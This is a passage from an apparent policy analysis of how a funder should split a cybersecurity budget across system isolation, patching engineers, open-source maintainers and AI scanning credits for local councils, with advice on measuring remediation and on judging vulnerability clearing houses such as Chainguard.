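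| 160 scans at $625 each | No extra fixes | 0 |

The funder should first spend $500,000 on isolating all 25 unsupported systems, then $300,000 on three engineers, which is enough for the other 75 councils. The last $200,000 should go to two maintainers, because they would avoid 3,000 exposed days per $100,000, while isolating supported systems as well would avoid at most about 2,900. This plan avoids 68,100 exposed days in total: 51,300 from isolation, 10,800 from the engineers and 6,000 from the maintainers. It spends nothing on scanning credits.

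Isolation still ranks above the patching team even if the estimates are quite wrong. It would have to cost $57,000 per system, nearly three times the assumed price, for the patching team to be an equally good use of money. Isolation also keeps working in the second year with some upkeep, while the engineers need another year's pay.

The answer depends on how many organisations the funder counts. If it counts every organisation that uses the library, a maintainer becomes as valuable as isolation once 171 organisations use it. With 5,000 organisations using it, one maintainer would avoid 300,000 exposed days, far more than the whole regional plan. A national government or large foundation should therefore spend much more on maintainers, while an association of councils can reasonably start with its own old systems. If every funder considers only its own area, maintainers will get too little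 money, so national funders have a strong reason to pay them.

Credits become worth buying if the patching team uses them. Its three engineers install 900 updates a year, spending a little over five hours on each one. If $20,000 of AI use cut the time per update to three and a half hours, two engineers could do the work. The funder would save $80,000, enough to isolate four more systems.

This calculation undervalues scanning because it starts when a flaw becomes public, which leaves out the benefit of finding a flaw before criminals do. A supplier that owns its code and has engineers free to repair it could make good use of a scan. The funder could set aside perhaps $20,000 for such suppliers and increase the amount if they release fixes promptly.

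### How to tell whether the help works

The funder should judge success by how many serious flaws recipients have removed and how many days of exposure they have avoided. The number of flaws found is a poor measure, since anyone can increase it by running another scan. For each flaw, the funder needs to know when it was disclosed, when the supplier released a fix, and when the recipient installed the fix or isolated the affected system. If the recipient can't give the last date, the funder should count the flaw as open.

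The funder also needs to know what would have happened without its money. It probably can't help all 100 councils at once, so it could draw lots to decide which 50 go first. If the first group's median remediation time falls from 59 days to 35 in six months and the second group's falls from 59 to 52, the programme probably accounts for about 17 of the 24 days. The other seven may come from better tools or faster suppliers that helped both groups. This comparison costs almost nothing if the funder plans it before work begins, but is very hard to make once every council has received help.

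A support programme should report the slowest tenth of councils separately, because a good median can hide them. It can also go wrong by attracting mainly councils that already have enough staff to fill in the application. If the same ten councils use most of the engineers' time, someone should visit the others instead of waiting for them to ask.

A growing backlog is the clearest warning that a patching team or clearing house is failing. Chainguard says of its pool of undisclosed findings that "if our pool is growing, we're failing". If the number of confirmed flaws waiting for a fix keeps rising, the funder should pause new scans and pay for repairs until that number starts to fall.

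Chainguard suggests asking every clearing house for its median time from finding a flaw to producing a tested fix, how many fixes need no human work, and what share of fixes the original project has accepted. It has promised to publish its own figures. The accepted share also shows how dependent customers are becoming on the clearing house. A SaaS vendor that leaves can still get fixes from the original maintainers if they have accepted them, but it would reopen any flaw that is fixed only in the clearing house's version.

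Chainguard thinks members can switch easily because they can send their findings elsewhere. That may be true for findings, but a vendor that takes 400 rebuilt packages from one company would have to replace and test them all. Before signing, the vendor should try moving five packages to another source and time the work. If the five take two engineers a week, moving all 400 would take them about a year and a half.
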